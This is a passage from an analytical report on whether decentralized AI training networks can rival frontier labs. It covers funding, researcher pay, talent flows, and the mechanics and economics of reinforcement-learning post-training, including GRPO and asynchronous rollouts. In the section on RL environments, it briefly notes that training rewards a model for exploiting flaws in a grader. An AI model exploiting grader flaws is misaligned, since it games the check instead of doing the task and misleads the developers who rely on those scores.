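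Brukhman's longer-term answer in Fair Observer is to give contributors a direct financial return from the models they help train. He presents this as a solution to an old problem with open models, which are expensive to build but cost almost nothing to copy. Sharing the income does not solve that problem by itself, because any company can download an open model and sell access to it without paying the people who trained it. Pluralis's approach, in which no member holds the whole model, could protect the income, but it would give up the openness that attracts many supporters of decentralized AI.

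The model would also have to be good enough to sell. It would compete with open-weight models that are free to download, the best of which are far stronger than any model a network has pretrained. This makes the first few years hard to finance, because a network needs many contributors to train a competitive model but can't pay them until it has one to sell.

Specialized models may offer a way around this. Brukhman argues that people in fields such as biology and materials science want models trained for their own problems, which take much less computing power than a frontier model. These models might also attract volunteers. Folding@home's contributors donated computing time to medical research, and people may be less willing to do the same for a general-purpose chatbot that investors hope to profit from. Success in these fields would make decentralized AI useful without bringing it much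 closer to the frontier in general ability.

### If the labs' funding falls

The labs' advantage in money depends partly on continued investment, and some of the investors also do business with the labs. Seven companies bought Anthropic's $26.0 billion of private shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or memory or rent out computing power. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Google could lose money on its Anthropic shares as well as revenue from a very large customer.

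Future commitments are also far larger than current revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI raised its planned computing spending from $600 billion to $856 billion between February and July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In 2025 it spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, citing the Financial Times). In December it cut its fundraising target to $20 billion while expecting to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*). The hyperscalers have less room to help than they once did. Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in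 the third quarter.

However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as a case study, judged in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million, even after $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the November share sales added about $118 billion.

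If Anthropic's revenue stopped tomorrow, that $264 billion would cover its present computing bill of about $40 billion a year for six and a half years. But if the bill kept growing 4-fold a year, the money would last only until

(40 / ln 4) × (4^t − 1) = 264

which gives t ≈ 1.7 years. Anthropic can therefore sustain its current size far more easily than its current growth. A fall in funding would probably slow the labs' expansion long before it forced them to give up the computing power they already have.

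A downturn would both help and hurt the networks. They own little hardware and owe little on it. The chips would still exist after a crash, and if rents fell, owners would give up less income by joining a training run, so networks could attract machines with smaller rewards.

But their own funding would probably fall sooner and further. The start-ups depend on venture capital, the token-funded networks depend on payments that lose value as soon as buyers lose interest, and neither group has much revenue. Chips would become cheaper only later, as contracts ended and owners looked for new customers, and a network that had already run out of money could not afford them. Anthropic could use its large cash reserve to buy or rent the same chips.

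Even if the labs' largest runs stopped growing, the networks would need 5.7 years of 5-fold annual growth to close a 10,000-fold gap. They would have to sustain that growth in a market where investors had just stopped funding AI.

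## Talent

The labs also spend their money on people. The argument that this widens their lead rests on three claims: few researchers know how to train a frontier model, the labs can pay and equip them better than anyone else, and outsiders cannot quickly copy what they discover. The evidence on scarcity and pay is strong, but the evidence on copying is mixed because decentralized networks' own training methods came partly from Google and partly from small teams.

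### Pay

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Senior staff can earn far more. During its 2025 hiring spree, Meta offered researchers at rival labs packages, including shares, that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Fortune, 2026).

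Such offers can make sense because an improvement is worth more to a company with more computing power. An idea that made all of OpenAI's computing 1% more efficient would save about $500 million of its 2026 commitment. The same idea would have saved about $11,000 on Covenant-72B, at data center prices.

Start-ups struggle to match this pay. Fortune (2026) reported in January that even new labs with huge early funding rounds could not afford many cash packages in the high six or seven figures. They can offer shares, but those are riskier than shares in Google or Anthropic.

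Decentralized projects have far less to spend than frontier labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm that analyzes hiring, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. There appears to be no comparable count for decentralized projects, but their funding roughly limits how many researchers they could hire. At $350,000 each, the start-ups' $145 million would pay about 410 researchers for one year and leave nothing for computing.

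Some researchers will accept less money in exchange for access to computing power, influence over what gets built or the freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A small project can offer influence and freedom, but not much computing power.

### Where researchers go

The newer labs are hiring quickly. Zeki's data show research and engineering staff growing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, though from much smaller bases than Google's. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

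Older figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire show smaller differences. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those people had joined before Meta's 2025 offers pushed up researchers' pay.

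Much of this movement is between labs. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Such moves can change which lab is ahead, but they don't help the networks catch up. Epoch AI notes that researchers also leave universities for companies with more computing power.

People who leave frontier labs to found companies might spread expertise more widely, but the best known have raised enormous sums. David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, started Ineffable Intelligence with a $1.1 billion seed round, more than seven times the decentralized start-ups' combined funding. Such funding doesn't guarantee a stable team. Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year.

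Decentralized projects could appeal to researchers who dislike working in secret. Nolan describes frustration among Google DeepMind staff who joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products. In 2025 the lab also tightened its internal review of papers and began delaying some sensitive ones by six months. However, the destinations Nolan names are other labs and conventional start-ups, not decentralized projects.

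### What Meta's hiring spree delivered

Meta's recent history is the closest thing to a test of what expensive researchers can achieve. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which did well on benchmarks partly because Meta had tuned special versions of the model for them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to Understanding AI. Meta had plenty of money, with capital spending of $72.2 billion that year.

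In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labeling company Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI unit. Wang had sent Mark Zuckerberg a memo about how to rebuild. Its first principle, as Zuckerberg recalled it in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), was that "talent density" matters more than a large staff.

The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and ranked behind only three others on a general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In July, an updated version scored 51 against 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). That put it level with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, a Chinese company with a far smaller computing budget. Meta released Muse Wonder in October and said it had reached the frontier. Vals, an outside evaluation firm, ranked the model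 first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other tests, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026).

Llama 4 suggests that money and chips aren't enough without the right team, and Muse Wonder suggests that a rich company can recover within about 16 months by hiring one. But Meta was also adding computing power. Its capital spending was on course to nearly double in 2026, and it trained Muse Wonder in a new gigawatt-scale data center. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger, stronger pretrained model. The new researchers may be largely responsible for that pretrained model too, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much they contributed.

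### Why researchers achieve more with more chips

The same researcher learns more with more chips, because small tests can mislead. A team limited to models of 2.4 billion parameters could reasonably have expected DiLoCo's learning penalty to disappear in larger models. Charles and colleagues had enough chips to test models of up to 10 billion parameters, and found that the penalty had stopped shrinking.

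Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can largely replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which description fits AI research. They compared how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed:

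ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K is research computing, H the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of computing. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a company raises its computing per employee by σ percent. Researchers and computing are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The value of σ matters a great deal to a team with few chips. In the standard formula behind this equation, with equal weight on both inputs for illustration, research effort is

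(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

and L is the amount of research labor. Let K and L both equal 1 at a frontier lab. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a team with a tenth of the lab's computing could match its research effort with 2.5 times as many equally good researchers. Even a team with a thousandth of the computing would need only 3.1 times as many.

The second estimate, which assumes that experiments must grow along with frontier models, was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no number of extra researchers can make up for missing chips.

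The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no measure of how good the staff were. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The decentralized projects are at a disadvantage under either estimate, because they probably have fewer researchers than the labs as well as fewer chips.

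### What small teams have invented

Small computing budgets haven't prevented important discoveries. DeepSeek developed two methods that Epoch AI cites as signs of great research taste. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses what a model has to remember about earlier tokens, which saves memory when it handles long texts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Older methods often train a second model to predict how well each attempt should score. GRPO instead has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares them:

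advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successes get +1.73 and the failures get −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, without needing the second model.

However, DeepSeek was short of computing power only compared with the largest labs. DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B.

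Covenant AI worked on SparseLoCo with researchers from Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal. Pluralis developed the compression method that lets consumer graphics cards share one model. Both methods address slow connections, which a lab with its own fiber-optic links has less reason to work on.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers broader evidence that discovery can take little compute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, which is less than a single Covenant node. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/12,000 of the Covenant-72B run.

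These figures leave out failed experiments, most later tests in larger models, and anything the labs kept secret. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about twice as much as the whole Covenant-72B training run.

Barnett suggests that researchers with less computing power would design experiments that need less of it and give up on weak ideas sooner. Epoch AI adds that such researchers have a reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of computation, whereas a failed experiment in a lab's enormous training run would be very costly. But a network may have the money for only one large run, in which case a failure like Consilience hurts the network more than a failed run hurts a lab.

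Epoch AI doubts that companies with less computing power will innovate more than the labs, since transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. The transformer is weak evidence that computing power was the reason, because its experiments needed so little of it. Google's advantage there was more likely its researchers.

DiLoCo also came from Google, even though scattered machines need it more than data centers do, and Google DeepMind was still publishing improvements to it in 2026. A six-month delay in publishing such work would matter little to decentralized networks, whose best model was three to four years behind the frontier when it was released. They would lose much more if the labs stopped publishing it. The labs can also use everything that DeepSeek, Covenant AI and Pluralis publish, so small teams gain no lasting advantage from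 openness.

### Attempts to separate talent from computing power

No study so far isolates the effect of researchers' skill on the labs' lead. The closest is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modeled each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as

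ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period + company + remainder

The period term measures progress shared by all developers, and the company term measures how much better a developer's models do than their date and training computation would predict. A company term of v has the same effect as multiplying training computation by 10^(v/0.79). DeepSeek's 0.28 is equivalent to a factor of 2.3 over small developers, and Microsoft's 1.41 to a factor of about 60. OpenAI's 0.81 is equivalent to a factor of about 10, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero.

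At the frontier, computation mattered far more than these company differences. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the left side of the equation rose by 2.5. Added computation contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company differences 0.3, while GPT-4.5's unusually low efficiency subtracted 1.3 (figures are rounded). The study's estimate of GPT-4.5's computation, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks too high, since it is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. But even if GPT-4.5 used no more computation than Grok 4, computation would still contribute 2.2.

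Know-how mattered more in small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to score 15% after correcting for guessing fell 50-fold, and companies' own methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did. This is more encouraging for decentralized networks, whose models are small and far from the frontier.

The company term also reflects better datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers, so it does not measure talent alone. The computation term includes some of the effect of talent, because keeping a huge run working takes expert engineers and investors may give more money to companies with famous researchers. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, and when they added the ten in their data, computation explained less of the progress at the frontier.

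*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a direct test, in which a lab would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

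## Post-training: its pace and whom it favours

Mertens and colleagues mostly left out reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to post-training. Post-training has raised the labs' scores quickly since late 2024. Unlike pretraining, it requires developers to pay for creating tasks and grading answers as well as for running chips. But much of the work consists of small, separate jobs that scattered computers can do.

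### Learning from examples and from attempts

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or a stronger model write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model being trained learns to predict those answers token by token, much as it did with other text in pretraining. This teaches it a format and style for its answers.

Reinforcement learning follows. In DeepSeek's GRPO, the model writes a group of rollouts for one task, often 8 or 16, and each rollout's advantage depends on how its score compares with the rest of the group. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the rollouts succeed, the average score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are therefore

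correct rollout: √((1 − p) / p)

wrong rollout: −√(p / (1 − p))

A rare success changes the model more than a common one. When one rollout out of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. When two are correct, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which means that GRPO also reinforces the wrong turns in an attempt that ended well. To keep the model from changing too much at once, developers track a ratio for each token:

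ρ = probability under the updated model / probability under the model that wrote it

They stop adjusting a token's probability once ρ passes a limit. With an upper limit of 1.2, for example, training stops raising the probability of a token in a successful rollout once that token has become 20% more likely.

A group in which every rollout succeeds, or every rollout fails, teaches the model nothing. Each score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero, and the computation spent on the eight attempts is wasted. If the model solves a task with probability s on each attempt, the chance that this happens in a group of G rollouts is

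s^G + (1 − s)^G

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Developers therefore need tasks of the right difficulty for each model, and they need new ones as the model improves.

### How much post-training has added

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. Their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), which reports figures from Kaplan. These scores, including the two that Lorica compared, come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's version, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o3 about 147, so the gap between them is 18 points instead of 22.

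Either gap is large. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that ten times as much training computation adds about 9 points. At that rate, a developer using unchanged methods would need roughly 90 to 230 times as much computation to gain 18 to 22 points. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from conventional models.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876, lower than o3's, but scores only 137. Its better pretraining did not make up for the reinforcement learning o3 received.

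Some of o3's gain came from longer reasoning rather than better judgment at each step. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL helps mostly by letting models use longer chains of thought productively, and that the improvement at a fixed answer length is too small to drive AI progress. If so, much of the cost of a better answer comes when someone uses the model. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, also says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that doubling the computation behind an answer can bring only a small gain.

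Developers outside the frontier labs have also gained from this kind of training. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. On Epoch AI's scale, the version that reasons at length scores 144.8 and the one that answers directly scores 139.0. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7, against 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month earlier. These gaps of six or seven points understate the value of post-training as a whole, because the weaker model in each pair had also had some.

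### One speed-up or a continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted later scores, mainly those from the following six months.

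Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not determine the exact rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fit its scores best. Models on this test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress harder to detect.

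The three measures that accelerated are weighted heavily toward math and programming, where a program can check the answer. That fits the idea that RL caused the speed-up, but it also means progress in other kinds of work may have been slower. Labs started using more RL, more computation per answer and visible reasoning steps within the same few months, so the study cannot separate their effects.

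The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The commentator suspects that Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale reasoning RL later, whereas many people credit coding agents for its speed-up.

Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that timing. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and November 2025, then by about 23 a year until June 2026. But the second period lasts only half a year, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points.

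Whether nostalgebraist is right matters for followers. If large-scale RL brings each developer a single speed-up, a developer that adopts it late falls behind for a while and then stops losing ground. The frontier gains 14 points a year and a developer without reasoning RL gains 6, so a year's delay widens the gap by 8 points. If coding agents caused the second speed-up instead, followers will also need agents of similar quality to keep pace.

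### What more RL computation buys

RL at first accounted for a small share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

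Growth on that scale cannot last long. The rapid growth in RL came partly from moving money into a neglected stage. If a developer starts with RL at 3.75% of pretraining computation, a tenfold increase brings it to 37.5%, and a 27-fold increase makes the two equal. After that, the RL budget can keep growing tenfold with each new model only if the total budget grows nearly as fast.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* links this move to the end of a long period of growth in pretraining. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining computation as earlier models, but OpenAI soon retired it, and labs turned to large amounts of RL on existing models. RL uses computation inefficiently in one respect. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it, whereas in pretraining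 the model can learn from every token.

Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out how RL improves with computation. They trained models on math problems and measured how often the models solved 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

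R is the success rate after computation C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the model approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, C_mid brings 50% of the gain, ten times as much computation brings 91%, and a hundred times as much brings 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points.

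The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer. The old recipe could not have reached 0.61 with any amount of computation. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, but the researchers could often detect this early by fitting a curve to the first results. For their best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

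These findings help small teams, which can now use the published recipe without repeating the experiments and estimate from a shorter run whether a longer one is worth paying for. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed for older chips, 400,000 hours would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million, and GB200s cost more. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but Khatri and colleagues note that such experiments are out of reach for most academics.

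The flattening curve does not mean the labs will soon run out of gains. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so any such curve has to flatten. Khatri and colleagues also kept the model and the training problems fixed within each curve. In their tests, a larger model had a higher ceiling, and labs can also move on to harder problems when the old ones stop helping.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such forecasts are less dependable outside one narrow setting. Early results predicted later ones better or worse depending on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

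### What environments cost

An RL environment combines a task, a setting for the model to work in, and a grader. In competition math, a question and its answer are almost enough. To train a model to fix software, a developer also needs a working copy of the program and tests that distinguish a real repair from a false one. Grading a legal memo or a financial plan takes experts or a model that imitates their judgment. Any flaw in a grader is harmful, because training rewards a model for exploiting it.

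Dubois says the RL behind early reasoning models such as o1-preview relied mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and that OpenAI has since extended it to messier work. Separate teams improve the model in particular fields. Dubois's team decides which improvements go into the final version, trains it on a very large number of GPUs and makes sure progress in one field does not cause inconsistent behavior in another. A decentralized start-up cannot staff an operation like this.

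The environments are also expensive. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That is about seven times the decentralized start-ups' $145 million.

But an environment is software, so its builder can share it at almost no cost. In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public collection where anyone can publish tasks or train on other people's. Such collections can spread the work of building environments across many contributors, even when the training happens in one place. They do not include the private tasks that labs commission from experts.

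Followers can also learn from tasks that have become too easy to teach the leaders much. Suppose a frontier model solves each problem in a set 99% of the time, a weaker model solves each one half the time, and both train on groups of eight attempts at the same problem. The frontier model learns nothing from 92% of its groups, because all eight attempts succeed, while the weaker model learns from more than 99% of its groups. A follower can therefore make progress with older, cheaper environments, though it will need harder ones as it approaches the frontier.

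The labs' advantage from environments is therefore greatest in work that programs cannot easily check. Outsiders can more easily copy the labs in math and code, where Epoch AI also found the clearest acceleration.

### Strong starting models and user data

RL needs fewer rollouts when the starting model is strong. If a model solves a hard task on 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. If it solves the task on 0.1% of attempts, 0.8% of groups do. The stronger model therefore gets about 71 times as many of these useful mixed groups from the same number of rollouts.

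A deeper reason would be that RL mainly brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, which is close to Pachocki's view of most methods in modern AI. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of this idea by using GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 math problems, then letting the models try each test problem up to 1,024 times.

Most commonly, training made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. This was especially common in math. Training had made successful approaches more frequent while nearly eliminating others that occasionally worked.

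On a planning task called BoxNet, by contrast, RL raised the Qwen model's success rate on the first try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore widen the range of problems that a model solves in practice, mostly on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches may have been rare rather than new, since an approach that the starting model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of being absent from 16 attempts.

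The starting model also affected results outside math. After the same training, the Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning was riskier still, and it made the Gemma model worse on every test outside math. The fine-tuning examples came from a larger Qwen model, whose way of reasoning probably suited the smaller Qwen model better than it suited Gemma.

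Networks are at a severe disadvantage if they start from models they pretrained themselves. Covenant-72B's chat version solved about a quarter of a set of competition math problems, so it would learn little from the hardest tasks. Networks can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model, as Prime Intellect did, but they then depend on another company to release a good one, and they start as far behind the frontier as that model is.

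The value of user data is harder to assess, because there appears to be no public measurement of how much it improves a model. Labs can see what customers ask for, where their models fail and which answers people accept. Dubois says that OpenAI now trains its models to be useful to people in their work, and a large user base should help with that. Decentralized networks have few users of their own, so if the data matters a great deal, they are at a disadvantage that open-weight models do little to remove.

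### Why rollouts suit a network

Much of the computing time in RL goes into generating rollouts. Epoch AI notes that the training step takes about twice as many operations as generation, but generation uses more chip-hours because memory slows it down.

QwQ-32B, the starting model for INTELLECT-2, illustrates this. At 16 bits per parameter, its parameters take up 64 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of them to produce each new token. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one reading takes

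64 × 10⁹ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.019 seconds

In that time the chip could do about 1.9 × 10¹³ operations, but a single token requires only 6.4 × 10¹⁰, so the chip would have to write about 300 rollouts at once to keep its processors busy. Each unfinished rollout also takes up memory, and an 80-gigabyte chip has little to spare after loading the model. Training works on finished text, so it can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

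Machines generating rollouts do not need to communicate with each other. A rollout of 16,384 tokens, at 32 bits per token, is about half a megabit, which a home connection can upload in about a hundredth of a second. By contrast, a node training with DiLoCo must send an update for the whole model.

Most of the data travels in the other direction, because the machines need the new parameters whenever training changes the model. For QwQ-32B, the parameters total 512 gigabits, which take about 12 minutes to download at the median speed of Pluralis's contributors and 43 minutes at 200 megabits per second. If every machine stopped to wait for each update, the machines would spend most of their time idle.

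Asynchronous RL avoids the wait by letting machines work with an older version of the model:

1. The training cluster publishes version t of the model.
2. Each rollout machine downloads it in the background and keeps writing with the version it already has.
3. Machines send back finished rollouts, which may come from version t − 2 or t − 5.
4. The training cluster passes each rollout through the current model to see how likely that model would have been to write it.
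5. It corrects for the difference, updates the model and publishes version t + 1.

The correction weights each token by ρ, the probability the current version of the model gives it divided by the probability the old version gave it. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, ρ is 0.5 and the token counts half as much in the update. Developers cap large ratios so that a few unusual tokens do not dominate the update.

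Delay does not have to hurt the results. Khatri and colleagues got their best results by letting training run up to eight steps ahead of the rollouts. This asynchronous method reached about the same ceiling as a more conventional one but needed less computation, because fewer chips sat idle. If a network can tolerate eight steps of delay, a machine that takes 43 minutes to download the model can keep up as long as each training step lasts more than about five and a half minutes, ignoring the time spent writing the rollouts.

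But Khatri and colleagues ran these tests on one type of chip. Even on that chip, small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them distorted ρ, which is why higher numerical precision raised the ceiling so much. These differences are likely to be larger in a network with many kinds of hardware.

Memory also limits who can contribute. QwQ-32B at full size does not fit on one consumer graphics card. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project, which generated training data over the internet, used pipeline parallelism so that several machines could run one model together. This lets smaller machines contribute, but they then have to communicate for every token.

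### INTELLECT-2's small gains

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with asynchronous RL. The scattered rollout machines used about four times as much computation as the training nodes. Prime Intellect increased the rollout share by discarding groups in which every attempt had the same result, so the training nodes had less to process and the rollout machines had to generate more attempts.

Harder tasks require even more rollouts relative to training. With groups of eight attempts, a task that the model solves 10% of the time takes about 1.8 groups to produce one useful group, and a task it solves 1% of the time takes about 13. A network with many cheap machines and a small training cluster could therefore specialize in tasks where success is rare.

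The training cluster still limits the size of the run. With a four-to-one ratio, it does a fifth of the total work, so a run ten times as large needs a training cluster ten times as powerful unless the ratio changes. The cluster's chips also have to exchange gradients, so this part of the work has the same communication problems as pretraining.

The measured improvement over QwQ-32B was slight. In Prime Intellect's tests, the score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, and from 64.8% to 64.9% on the 2025 AIME. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the larger gain equals about two-thirds of a problem. The score rose from 66.1% to 67.8% on a set of programming problems and fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions.

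INTELLECT-2 nevertheless showed that hundreds of independent machines can supply usable rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model, though not that a network can produce the large gains labs have obtained from RL. It started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already given extensive reasoning training, so many of the easier improvements had been made before Prime Intellect began. A model without that training would have been a better test of how much a network can add.

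### Why INTELLECT-3 moved to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 Nvidia H200 chips in a single cluster for about two months. The model has 106 billion parameters and builds on an open-weight model from Z.ai.

Several features of the project favored a cluster. One was supervised fine-tuning, which has no rollouts to distribute and requires chips to combine their gradients. Another was the model's size, more than three times that of INTELLECT-2. Few home users could have taken part, because the model takes up 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a rollout machine would need at least two H200s to hold it. Downloading a new version would also take about 40 minutes at the median speed of Pluralis's contributors.

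Renting the cluster was also affordable. Two months on 512 chips comes to about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million to $2.2 million at Denain and Wu's prices for older chips. A decentralized run might have saved some of that money, but Prime Intellect would have had to manage unreliable machines and check strangers' work. The company specializes in internet training yet chose a cluster for its most ambitious model, so the savings from scattered hardware are probably still small compared with the trouble.

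That calculation could change in a much larger run. Covenant-72B's training took roughly 260,000 chip-hours on B200s, more than twice the 100,000 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took on slower chips. A network has already gathered enough hardware, then, for RL on the scale of early 2025. Matching the labs' current runs could require far more. If RL took half of a training run as large as Grok 4's, it would use about 2,000 times as much computation as R1-Zero's RL.

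Decentralized reinforcement learning (RL) has not grown as seemed likely after INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest such run at the end of December 2025, after INTELLECT-3 came out. Nous Research's Hermes 4.3 is only slightly larger than INTELLECT-2, and Covenant AI gave up its RL subnet when it left Bittensor.

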